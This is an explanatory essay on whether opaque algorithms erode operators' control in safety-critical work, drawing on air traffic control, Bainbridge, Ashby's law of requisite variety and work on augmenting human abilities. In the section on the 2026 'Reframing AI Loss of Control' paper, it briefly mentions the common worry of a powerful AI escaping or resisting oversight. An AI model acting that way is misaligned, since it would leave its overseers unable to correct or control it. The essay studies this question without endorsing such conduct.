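# Loss of human control through digitalisation: can opaque algorithms replace operators' judgement?

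## Operators, automation and situations nobody foresaw

In safety-critical work such as flying, air traffic control, running a chemical plant or examining patients, software now does much of what people once did by judgement. The concern about losing human control through digitalisation is that these people will lose the ability to run the process themselves, and will discover this when the software fails or a situation arises that its designers never thought of. Psychologists advising the US government on air traffic control warned in 1951 that pilots might lose manual skill by relying on the autopilot. Since then automation has spread much further into the work, and some of the newer software works in ways that even its builders cannot follow.

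Researchers use the term "operator" for someone who runs or supervises a hazardous process as it happens. The term includes pilots, controllers, plant operators and clinicians using a device on a patient, but not the managers who buy the software or the engineers who write it.

### What a controller does all day

Air traffic services divide the sky into sectors. The controller of a sector has to keep its aircraft a minimum distance apart and keep them all moving. Tab Lamoureux, Chelsea Kramer and Catherine Dulude of the Canadian air traffic service NAV CANADA described how controllers do this on most days, when nothing goes wrong, in *People in Control?* (2024), an issue of HindSight, the magazine for operational staff published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. They watched and questioned eight controllers in four units. The controllers scanned their displays constantly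 and deliberately. They looked for clusters of aircraft that might need sorting out, traffic about to enter the sector, aircraft at a height meant for traffic going the other way, and anything green, the colour that marks an aircraft as available to them. They also ran the mouse over symbols and message lists and cleared alerts so that none lingered. Eight informal interviews prove little about controllers in general, but they suggest that controllers are busy even when they seem to be only watching.

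Some faults, such as radio failure, have been anticipated. Canadian controllers who plan traffic across the North Atlantic give each aircraft a route and height free of conflicts for the whole crossing, so that aircraft would stay apart even if all communication failed. A total loss of contact over the ocean would be rare and frightening, but nobody would need to improvise a way to keep aircraft apart, because the controllers assign these routes and heights before the aircraft leave the coast.

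An unanticipated situation is one that neither the system's designers nor the people who wrote its procedures foresaw. Rare events can be anticipated, such as an engine failure on take-off, which every airline pilot has rehearsed. Unanticipated situations usually arise from a combination of events. For example, the radio might fail just as the flight-data system starts attaching the wrong labels to aircraft on the screen. Each fault may have its own procedure, but the one for a lost radio depends on the labels being right.

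The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel explains in HindSight why such gaps never close. People who write procedures can draw only on events that have happened or that they can imagine, but the events that might happen over a system's lifetime have no obvious limit. He cites the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The law holds that whoever or whatever controls a system needs enough different responses to match the different states the system can get into. Control is lost when something happens that the controller cannot recognise or respond to. James Watt's governor of 1788, a spinning device that regulated steam, met this condition easily because a steam engine can do only a few things, far fewer than an airspace full of aircraft, weather and software.

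Only judgement is left at that point. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, the source of the warning about autopilots, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered a controller facing an emergency not quite like any he had seen. They thought that, with the right aptitude and training, he could draw on similar cases he had lived through or merely heard about, which no machine of their day could do.

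### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Under manual control, the operator works the levers, switches and valves, while under automatic control a machine adjusts itself to meet a goal, as a thermostat does. Much modern work falls between the two, in what engineers call supervisory control. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, but the computer itself runs the control loop. The person sets goals, watches the system, works out what has gone wrong and intervenes.

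In the Canadian sectors over the North Atlantic, controllers used to work mainly from flight strips, each carrying the details of one flight, and planned well ahead of the traffic. Now the software determines which separation rule applies to which aircraft and issues warnings. Controllers spend more of their time checking information, look less far ahead, and routinely handle far more aircraft than before. The added capacity is a gain, but it presumably also means that a busy sector could not simply go back to the old method at the old pace if the software stopped.

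In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Under what she called the classic approach, designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions.

In HindSight, Immanuel Barshi, who studies pilots and controllers at NASA, sorts operators' positions by their relation to the control loop. A pilot flying aerobatics in a small biplane is in the loop, and so is a controller issuing one clearance after another at a busy airport. Both have direct control and see at once what their actions do. Someone who sets the timer on a coffee maker and goes to bed is out of the loop. They have no control and get no feedback until morning, but they need neither. The awkward position is on the loop,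 where a person supervises the automation and has nothing to do except check that it does its job and step in if it does not.

Barshi asks the reader to imagine having to supervise the coffee maker all night. The machine would need an indicator of its current state, and its supervisor would have to know the order of the states, when each change was due and what might prevent it. Aircraft designers took a similar approach with the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its route. A small display names the automation's current mode, and airlines put great effort into teaching pilots the sequence of modes.

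Being out of the loop is dangerous when operators are responsible for supervising an automated process but no longer know what the process and the automation are doing. Researchers who write about automation accidents usually have such operators in mind when they use the phrase, rather than, for example, someone who sleeps harmlessly while a machine makes their coffee.

### Three different human problems

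When people say that automation makes operators worse, they often treat three separate problems as one. These problems have different causes, and fixing one may do nothing for the others.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of use. In the standard example, given by Fitts and colleagues, a pilot who routinely lets automatic equipment land the aircraft may lose some of the skill of landing it by hand. The remedy is practice with the automation switched off, in the air or in a simulator.

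A pilot can be out of the loop without having lost any skill. Barshi gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed into Soviet airspace. He thinks part of the cause was that the pilots had not recognised that their Boeing 747 was still in "heading mode" and had never switched to "navigation mode". More practice at flying by hand would not have helped them notice this. Automation helps when it shows its state plainly, announces a coming change and raises an alarm when an expected change fails to occur. Giving operators active tasks also helps, because people keep up with a situation better when they take part in it than when they only watch.

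Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Experimenters gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. These pilots had the skill to handle an engine and were paying attention, but they needed the habit of checking the alert against another instrument before acting. Barshi recommends "proper paranoia", the expectation that even a very reliable machine may go wrong at any minute.

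Real accidents combine these problems. The crew of flight 007 also failed to check their progress by other means, which looks like automation bias. But an experiment that measures one problem does not establish another. For example, a study in which doctors accept bad advice from a computer is not evidence that they have forgotten how to diagnose.

### What makes an algorithm opaque

An algorithm is opaque to the people relying on it when they cannot trace or predict its outputs, which can happen for different reasons. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on artificial intelligence in medicine, adopts the scholar Jenna Burrell's classification of these reasons. The classification applies equally well to a control room, for example to a tool that warns a controller of aircraft on converging paths.

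The vendor may keep the code secret. Burrell calls this intentional concealment, and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose scheme *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) adopts, calls it "proprietary opacity". A regulator or a contract can solve this by requiring disclosure. Or the code may be open to anyone, but the controller lacks the training to read it. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy. Teaching and a good manual can both reduce it.

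The remaining possibility is that nobody wrote the rules. Machine learning software extracts patterns from large amounts of data and stores them as a mass of numerical weights. Burrell describes a mismatch between that kind of mathematics and human reasoning. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes the same point about programmers, who can see that the patterns are useful without knowing how they came about. Disclosure and training do not help much here, because there is no readable explanation to disclose or teach. It is less clear how deep the problem goes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which deals mainly with military systems, distinguishes opacity in practice, where a model is too big for anyone to work through, from opacity in principle, where perhaps no human being could understand it. On this account, learned models always have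 a good deal of the first kind and often have the second too. However, *Public Constitutional AI* points out that some simpler learned models are readable as they stand.

Barshi reports that airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, increasingly rely on neural networks to produce flight plans. The networks weigh winds, aircraft weight, crew hours, passenger connections and many other factors, and how they arrive at a plan is mostly opaque to the dispatcher.

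Most of the historical evidence about operators and automation concerns conventional software. Engineers wrote the rules of an autopilot or a plant controller and could read them, but the users often could not follow them. Barshi traces the literature from 1989 to 2024 on "automation surprises", cases where the machine did something its supervisor had not expected. That literature mostly describes capable people losing track of logic that somebody at the manufacturer could have explained.

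Some of this evidence should carry over to learned models. Skill decays because people stop using it, so it can hardly matter whether the machine that took over the task has readable code. Staying on the loop may be harder with a learned model. Barshi advises controllers to learn the logic and rationale of their systems, but a learned model may have none that anyone can teach. Regulators face a related difficulty. Tony Licu, who heads a technology division at EUROCONTROL, notes in the same issue of HindSight that aviation certification demands repeatability and transparency, which may not be easy to demonstrate for AI.

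### The question of 1951

The report by Fitts and colleagues is the usual starting point for arguments about how to divide work between people and machines. Ten psychologists wrote it, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor, for the board planning America's future air navigation system. They considered which functions to give to people and which to machines, and sketched four possible systems. The first was fully automatic, and people only built and maintained it. In the second, automatic machinery did the work and people monitored it. In the third, semi-automatic machinery did most of the work, but people kept certain critical functions. In the fourth, people remained in charge and had much better displays, computers and communications to help them.

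To help choose, the authors drew up what is now called the Fitts list. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. They judged that machines were better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

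The authors rightly hedged the list by saying that they could not foresee what machines people would one day build. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine learning now finds general patterns in masses of cases, so machines now partly have at least one ability that the list credited to people. Later critics made the deeper objection that substitution, meaning giving a machine a function that a person used to perform, also changes the rest of the person's job, so nobody can decide what to automate by going down the list item by item.

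The authors' warning about monitoring has held up better. They reasoned that an operator who has to take over in an emergency must know the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it, but that monitoring is among the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert. They urged "great caution" about assuming that people could watch a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and proposed instead that machines watch people and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. They drew on some laboratory work on inattention, but presented the idea as a hypothesis that needed testing and acknowledged that people did monitor electrical substations. The chairman of the committee that commissioned them expected readers to disagree.

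Readers still disagree about whether machines should replace operators' judgement, and they have settled into three positions. Hollnagel argued in HindSight in the winter of 2021–2022 that people lose control "gradually and irretrievably" when they replace human functions with technology nobody fully understands. Advocates of amplification want machines to extend what operators can perceive, work out and do, while the operators still perform the function themselves. Others would hand the task over wherever the machine does it better, and accept that people will lose the skill.

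## The argument that control is gradually and irretrievably lost

The claim that people are losing control for good comes from Hollnagel's *The Many Meanings of AI*, a three-page opinion piece written for working controllers and pilots. Hollnagel did not lay out his reasoning step by step, so the numbered premises below are a rough reconstruction.

1. To stay in control, people must know what they are doing and be able to imagine what may come of it. He asserts this without explaining why control requires either.
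2. Machines can do neither. He asserts this too, in a single sentence.
3. Digital technology relies on algorithms that are highly effective but that people understand poorly, and AI is worse in this respect. He gives no example or evidence.
4. People accept these algorithms one by one because each is convenient, and they overlook the drawbacks. He illustrates this with social networks and says that less conspicuous uses are just as worrying.
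5. People break problems into parts and solve each part as if it had nothing to do with the others, which makes it impossible to grasp what all the solutions do together. This is an argument, though a short one.
6. They then meet the resulting trouble with more technology, and the trouble grows. He argues for this partly from history. In the mid-1940s engineers built partly self-controlling systems that were too fast and complicated for an unaided person, and often responded by using even more technology to do what people could not do well enough.
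7. People therefore lose control gradually, and cannot get it back.

The claim that control is lost gradually has some support here, because people who accept algorithms one at a time never face a single decision about whether to give up control. There is no separate argument that the loss is irretrievable. The vicious circle of trouble and technology would explain why things keep getting worse if nobody intervenes, but not why nobody could intervene. Hollnagel blames the way people use digitalisation rather than digitalisation as such, and recommends using it to support what people do well so that they stay in control. He may mean that control is irretrievable only once it has gone, which would leave time to change course. That claim would need evidence from places where people have lost control and tried to recover it.

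He also sets a very high standard when he objects to technology that is "not fully comprehensible". Nobody fully comprehends an airliner, but pilots can control one without knowing the metallurgy of its engines because they can predict how the engines will respond to the thrust levers. Operators need to predict a machine's behaviour well enough to choose their next action, and some opaque algorithms may allow that.

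The premise about awareness is harder to defend because it conflicts with what Hollnagel wrote three years later. His 2024 article in HindSight uses "regulator" for whoever or whatever maintains control, including Watt's steam governor, which is aware of nothing. Some machines also work out future outcomes, at least in a narrow sense. In the same issue, Alex Bristol, chief executive of the Swiss air traffic service skyguide, describes iFACTS, a set of British tools that highlights possible future conflicts between aircraft and lets controllers test their options in advance. The premise is more plausible if it covers only situations that nobody planned for, because someone then has to imagine an outcome that the designers never included, which a conventional tool like iFACTS cannot do.

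### The law of requisite variety

The 2024 article relies on the law of requisite variety, which also has an exact form. The British cybernetician Ashby (1956) derived it from a simple game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. One player, the disturbance, picks a row in a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they meet gives the outcome, and the regulator's goal is to keep the outcomes within an acceptable range. "Variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities, so the regulator's variety is the number of different responses it has.

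Suppose that 12 kinds of disturbance can hit an air traffic sector, that the controller has three responses, and that, as Ashby required, no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the controller can steer at most three disturbances to that outcome. The 12 disturbances must therefore produce at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. If only one of these is safe, at least nine of the disturbances lead to unsafe outcomes, however well the controller chooses.

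Ashby preferred to measure variety by its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The example gives about 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, which corresponds to four outcomes. The controller would need at least 12 responses to hold everything to a single outcome, and even 12 might not be enough, since they could be the wrong ones.

The controller must also recognise which disturbance has occurred. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information. A controller who has mastered all 12 responses but can only sort the disturbances into three groups has to give the same response to every disturbance in a group. At least one group contains four or more disturbances, so at least four outcomes remain, as before. By this arithmetic, a skilled operator who is out of the loop can have as little control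 as an unskilled operator who can identify every disturbance.

A controller can manage with fewer responses than there are disturbances if something absorbs disturbances without an active response, which is called buffering. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Heylighen and Joslyn explain that the often-quoted stronger form of the law, which requires at least as many responses as disturbances, is not true in general because it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment by only increasing or decreasing its random movements. Ashby also allowed for buffering and gave the tortoise's shell as an example. If each response gives the same outcome for two disturbances at a time, the minimum in the earlier example falls from four outcomes to two. The conflict-free routes over the North Atlantic are a buffer of this kind. An organisation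 can therefore compensate for lost skill by building in more slack.

The law sets the same limit whether the responses come from a controller, a computer or both, so it applies equally to an expert with thirty years' experience and to a neural network. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiments, because it is a statement about how entries in a table can be arranged.

### What a good regulator has to know

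Hollnagel also cites the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They considered a system that can be in various states, a regulator that can take various actions, and outcomes that depend on both. They called a regulator optimal if it made the outcomes as predictable as possible, that is, if it minimised their entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from the system's states to its own actions, taking one definite action for each state. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, although the theorem seems at first to show that control requires understanding.

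The proof starts with a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. This regulator is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes more predictable by more often choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator can therefore use several actions in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome. It can then drop all but one of them without making the outcomes less predictable, which leaves one action per state.

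In the theorem, "model" means only this mapping. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has such a mapping without understanding heat. Conant and Ashby add that a model may develop as someone improves the regulator, without anyone setting out to build it, which fairly describes how engineers train a neural network. The theorem therefore does not require awareness, a readable explanation or even a good outcome. A regulator that crashed every aircraft in the same way would score well on predictability, so someone still has to decide which outcome is wanted.

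The theorem also assumes that states occur with fixed or slowly changing frequencies. This assumption may fail in an unanticipated situation, and a mapping that was optimal last year may then be useless. Hollnagel cautions that what people usually call their model of a system is rarely a model in the formal sense.

Still, the theorem gives some support to his worry about poorly understood algorithms. An operator who supervises automation has to regulate the process and the automation together. To do this well, the operator must respond differently to different states of the automation, which is impossible if those states look the same from outside. The operator needs to know what the algorithm is doing and what it will do next, though not necessarily how it arrives at those actions.

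### Why nobody notices the combined effect

Hollnagel's 2024 article gives better support than the earlier one for his claim that piecemeal change makes its own consequences hard to see. He describes organisations as loops nested inside one another. Pilots and controllers work at the "sharp end", where they deal with the hazard directly and get feedback quickly. Supervisors, managers and government regulators work at progressively "blunter" ends. Reports about the actual work reach them through several layers, each of which filters and interprets the information, and they may wait months or years to learn whether a decision had the intended effect.

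Managers usually decide which software to buy. If each purchase slightly reduces what operators can do unaided, a manager may see the savings within a year but see the loss only after a rare failure. This would explain how sensible people could make a long series of decisions that they would have rejected if offered all at once, though Hollnagel does not draw this conclusion himself.

He borrows the term "requisite imagination" for the ability to foresee the key features of the future one is designing. Designers, trainers and procedure writers need it because the work they imagine differs from the work people actually do. In his view, workers close the gap by learning from experience and from each other, which lets them respond in more varied ways. Organisations learn more slowly, and mostly learn what to avoid.

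### Bainbridge's diagnosis

In 1983, Bainbridge explained in detail how automating a task weakens the person who used to do it, which neither of Hollnagel's articles does. Her argument begins with the tasks designers leave to operators because they cannot automate them. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and nobody may have thought about how to support the people who do them. Most of what remains is monitoring the automation and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

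Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which process operators moved a plant from one level of output to another. Experienced operators took as few actions as possible, and the output moved smoothly and quickly to the new level. Under inexperienced operators, it swung above and below the target. She reasons that physical skills, especially judging how much to adjust and when, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. If the plant then responds oddly to a correction, the operator cannot tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Because something is already wrong with the process at this point, the operator needs more skill than usual. However, the studies compared novices with experts and did not follow experts over time, so the claim that their skill fades is Bainbridge's inference.

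Operators also need to know how the process behaves so that they can devise a new strategy in an unusual situation. Bainbridge argues that monitoring undermines this knowledge because people recall efficiently only what they use often, and because they develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises will not replace this experience, because trainees have no framework for understanding what they hear.

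Even an operator with both kinds of ability needs a current picture of the process. Bainbridge points out that this picture takes time to build because it includes predictions and decisions that will be useful later, not just instrument readings. Operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must make decisions with minimal information.

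Bainbridge argues that operators cannot maintain this picture just by watching carefully. According to the laboratory studies of vigilance she cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

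Good automation makes monitoring even harder. Ashby described a good regulator as a barrier that stops disturbances from showing up in the things that matter. With a good automatic pilot, for example, passengers cannot tell that it is gusty outside. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault so well that operators see no trend on their instruments until the fault is beyond control.

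Bainbridge's most radical point is that operators who must check a computer's decisions have an impossible task. The organisation installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to make sure it does the job properly. If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so no person can check each step in real time. Operators can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree. This argument does not depend on opacity, because it would hold even if the operator could read every line of the program, provided that the program ran fast enough.

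She saw one solution, though it may be technically less efficient. If operators are to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that operators can follow. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to find where the disagreement begins. This solution is not possible with a learned model that has no readable rules, unless its designers add something that operators can follow.

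Finally, Bainbridge reported "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Nothing in Hollnagel's article comes as close to explaining why control might be lost for good. People who have forgotten a skill can often relearn it and teach it to others, but once they retire, their successors will never have learned it. Hollnagel quotes Bainbridge only on the tasks that designers leave to operators.

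Bainbridge's paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of her own. She reasons mostly from what psychologists then knew about memory, attention and skill. She describes what she expects to happen in a plant where people only monitor, but many real jobs mix monitoring with active work. Some operators also resist automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

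### Too much automation, or damage to the human loop

Hollnagel also cites Wiener and Curry (1980), who worried about automation in cockpits at about the time Bainbridge was worrying about it in control rooms. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, they questioned whether automating functions always made the whole system safer, and saw "some reason to believe" that cockpit automation had already passed its optimum point. They reviewed automatic control, the monitoring of complex systems, the psychological and social effects of automation, and warning systems, and offered design guidelines. They expected the lessons to apply to air traffic control and nuclear power as well.

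People operating a process by hand often see the effect of a mistake within seconds and correct it. Bainbridge drew on Wiener and Curry's examples of people making the same types of error when setting up and monitoring automatic equipment, where they may not get adequate feedback. Wiener and Curry also saw a problem with machines that fail gradually, since a slow decline in performance is harder to notice than a sudden stop. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

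Their position is milder than Hollnagel's. If automation has an optimal level, then some automation makes flying safer, and an industry that has automated too much could in principle automate less. Hollnagel uses their doubt about how much to automate to support the claim that replacing human functions leads to permanent loss, but that claim does not follow from their doubt.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. By this definition, people lose control when they can no longer reliably get what they want. Most writers on the subject, the paper observes, instead mean losing control of an AI system, often a very powerful one that escapes or resists oversight.

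On their account, control has four requirements. People must be able to set and revise goals, and they need both a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening and requisite variety. The goals of an organisation's parts must also be compatible enough for the parts to work together. AI can damage any of these without taking control itself. It can filter what people see, let their ability to decide weaken through disuse, or flood them with new disturbances, as when fake evidence swamps a court. Loss of control in this sense does not require superintelligence and, in their view, has long been possible.

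Chin and colleagues also distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it could do, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. A heating system may fail in a blizzard it could have handled if its owner has set it never to run at full power. The same distinction applies to operators. A pilot may be able to fly by hand but work for an airline that discourages it, or may hesitate to overrule a computer that is nearly always right. In both cases the pilot still has the skill, but in an emergency the result may be the same as if it had been lost.

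Their most useful advice for judging Hollnagel's argument is to ask who has lost control, and of what. An airline dispatcher who accepts flight plans from a neural network may have lost control of the route, while the airline still controls what it cares about, getting aircraft to their destinations safely and cheaply. Hollnagel uses "we" for operators, organisations and society as a whole. However, the paper is a conceptual framework, and its many cases illustrate how people could lose control but don't measure how often they do.

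### When a lost skill means lost control

The argument is incomplete because, under the law of requisite variety, keeping outcomes acceptable depends on the responses available to the operator and the machine together. If operators lose a response that the machine has, the two together may still have every response they had before.

In the example of the 12 disturbances, practised operators working by hand might be able to deal with eight. A machine takes over and deals with ten. Without practice, the operators can eventually deal with only three, all of which the machine also handles. Although they have lost most of their skill, only two kinds of disturbance now go unhandled instead of four. If the operators could never deal with those two, automation is an improvement as long as the machine runs. If they once could, the organisation can now handle four kinds of disturbance that it previously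 couldn't, but can no longer handle two that it could. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often each kind occurs and how much harm it does. When the machine stops, though, the operators can deal with only three kinds, compared with eight before automation.

Skill decay causes a loss of control in two circumstances. The machine may fail and leave the work to people who can no longer do it, or it may keep running in a situation that it cannot handle but practised operators could have. Machine failure matters less where the process can stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for plants where that is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in the air has to keep flying.

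The second needs a premise that Hollnagel never states, that practised operators can respond to unanticipated situations in ways the machine cannot. He partly supports it by saying that algorithms are good at well-defined problems. But he also says that the number of possible events has no obvious limit, and this counts against people too. Their advantage would have to come from an ability to improvise and learn on the spot. The argument therefore also needs Bainbridge's point that this ability depends on process knowledge that people keep only by using it.

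Several obstacles would probably make regaining lost control slow and expensive, but they do not show that it would be impossible. Besides the retirement of skilled operators, Chin and colleagues mention the cost of replacing an expensive AI system. They add that faster algorithms raise everyone's expectations of speed, so people need still more algorithms to keep up. Traffic has also grown, so North Atlantic controllers who relearned the old method perfectly would probably still have to turn some aircraft away. However, Chin and colleagues note that people often regain control once they fix whatever failed.

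## The case for amplifying human abilities instead of replacing them

Hollnagel points out that tools have long amplified human abilities. Levers and engines extended strength, telescopes and microscopes extended the senses, and the abacus and early writing extended calculation and memory. He concedes that amplification has worked less well for thinking than for physical strength. In his view, designers too often build tools to do what people cannot, instead of building on what people do well.

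### From amplified power to amplified intelligence

Hollnagel credits the idea to Ashby and dates it to 1961, the year of the printing he cites. It is at least five years older, since the bibliography in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Ashby's main paper on the subject, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, under 1956. In that paper, Ashby worried that people had "built a civilization beyond our understanding" and needed more intelligence than any human being has. He compared their position with that of Roman engineers who were short of muscle power. Breeding stronger slaves would not have helped the Romans much. The breakthrough came when people learned to control natural sources of power, so that a stoker shovelling coal could keep a whole factory running.

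Ashby thought intelligence, which he took to be the ability to select the right answer from all the possible ones, could be amplified in the same way. Suppose someone who knows two plumbers decides to ring Green and not Brown, a choice between two options, or one bit. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. The small selection has led to a much larger one. Similarly, people could specify that they wanted fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year, and a machine could search for a way of organising society that met all three conditions.

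Ashby is therefore an awkward precursor to Hollnagel. In Ashby's scheme, people choose the goal and the machine does most of the selecting, by trying possibilities until one meets the criterion. Nobody has to understand the answer it finds. His demonstration machine, the homeostat, drew on a random collection of about 300,000 settings, and he stressed that its designer had not foreseen which of them would work. Neural networks fit this description rather well, including the poorly understood ones that Hollnagel objects to.

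The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider came closer to what advocates now mean. His *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 he had tried to record what he did during his working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once, he spent several hours on calculations to make six experimental results comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that he was an inadequate sample, since he had observed only himself.

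Licklider also left very improbable situations to people, because the computers of his day halted when they reached a case that nobody had programmed. He pointed out that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If a hypothetical plant can go wrong in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one happening that year is almost 10 per cent.

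Licklider already saw designers of large control systems moving towards replacing operators instead of amplifying their abilities. The operators mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate, and he suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines". Bainbridge made a similar complaint 23 years later. But Licklider didn't expect people and computers to work together forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

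The case for amplifying human abilities weakens as machines improve if it depends on what machines cannot yet do. Sheridan observes in *Automation as alien* that machines have already overtaken people in many of the abilities at which the Fitts list rated people better. Anyone who wants operators to keep using their own judgement permanently therefore needs a reason that would still hold with better machines.

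One possible reason to amplify human abilities instead of replacing them is that people want to understand a problem as well as have it solved. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) included comprehension in his definition of augmentation, alongside faster and better solutions. He imagined an architect using a computer with a large screen to design a building on a hillside. The architect proposes a shape, asks for a view from the road, then changes the shape and looks again. When he checks for glare, the computer calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

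Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces a lasting disagreement to papers by Licklider and Engelbart. Licklider wanted a computer that people could think with as they would with a colleague, while Engelbart wanted an environment of tools under the person's control. Tong also finds that later writers use "augmented" and "symbiotic" so inconsistently that the terms overlap in some papers and exclude each other in others. We can therefore learn little about what operators will do from a vendor's claim that its product augments them.

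### Why the rest of the job does not stay the same

Engelbart saw that a new tool changes more than the task it was built for. He imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. Writers who could easily rearrange text would start with loose thoughts, try more arrangements, and eventually take on more complicated arguments. Engelbart welcomed this effect, but critics of substitution see it as a problem because designers tend to assume that the rest of the work will stay the same.

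Tony Licu gives a small example in HindSight's *Digitalisation and Human Performance* (2021). When Romania modernised its air traffic control in the 1990s, the planners intended to replace paper flight strips with electronic copies that algorithms would move and sort. The controllers closed the electronic strips and developed new ways of working, eventually using simple lists of the aircraft in their sector, and the radar screen became less cluttered. This turned out well because the designers tried the system on controllers and were willing to change it.

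Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods proposed in 1983 that designers should treat the operator and the machine as one "joint cognitive system" and judge how well the two perform together. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, used this idea to criticise the expert systems of the time, programs that offered diagnoses or other solutions. He described a hypothetical program that requests data and produces an answer, which the user accepts or rejects. The user would mostly serve as an interface between the machine and the world, and the designers would judge the program by how often its answer was right.

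The person overseeing the program would be responsible for the outcome, but might not dare to overrule the program if the penalty for doing so wrongly was too high. They would also need expertise to recognise wrong answers, but people build expertise by solving problems themselves. Woods quotes an account of software for laying out integrated circuits that did everything except connect five wires. The engineer who had to connect them did not know why the program had put anything where it had, and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

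Woods wanted machines to help people reach a decision instead of recommending one. A program might warn that a plan lacks something it depends on, point out a side effect, or answer the operator's what-if questions. He drew on studies of people who took computing problems to a human specialist. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the specialist asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two worked out together what the problem was. These studies support his view of good advice, but they are indirect evidence about machines. He still thought replacing the operator with an automated decision system was viable where the problem was a dangerous environment.

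### Showing operators the physics of the process

Ecological interface design is the most developed attempt to build a display that amplifies operators' abilities in situations its designers did not anticipate. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and the Canadian engineer Kim Vicente devised it for industrial plants around 1990. A conventional display shows the state of each component, such as an open valve or a tank that is 60 per cent full, and operators have to work out how the readings fit together. An ecological display also shows how physical laws, such as the conservation of mass and energy, relate the readings to each other. To find these relations, designers describe the plant at several levels, from its overall purpose, through its flows of mass and energy and the functions of its equipment, to the individual pumps and pipes.

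If water enters a tank at 10 litres a second and leaves at 7, the tank must gain 3 litres a second. If it gains only 1, either 2 litres a second are going somewhere else or an instrument is wrong. A display that puts the flows next to the gain makes the discrepancy visible whatever caused it, so its designers need not have foreseen that a particular pipe would crack. Nobody can list every possible fault in advance, but the physical laws that a fault will appear to break, such as conservation of mass, are few and well known.

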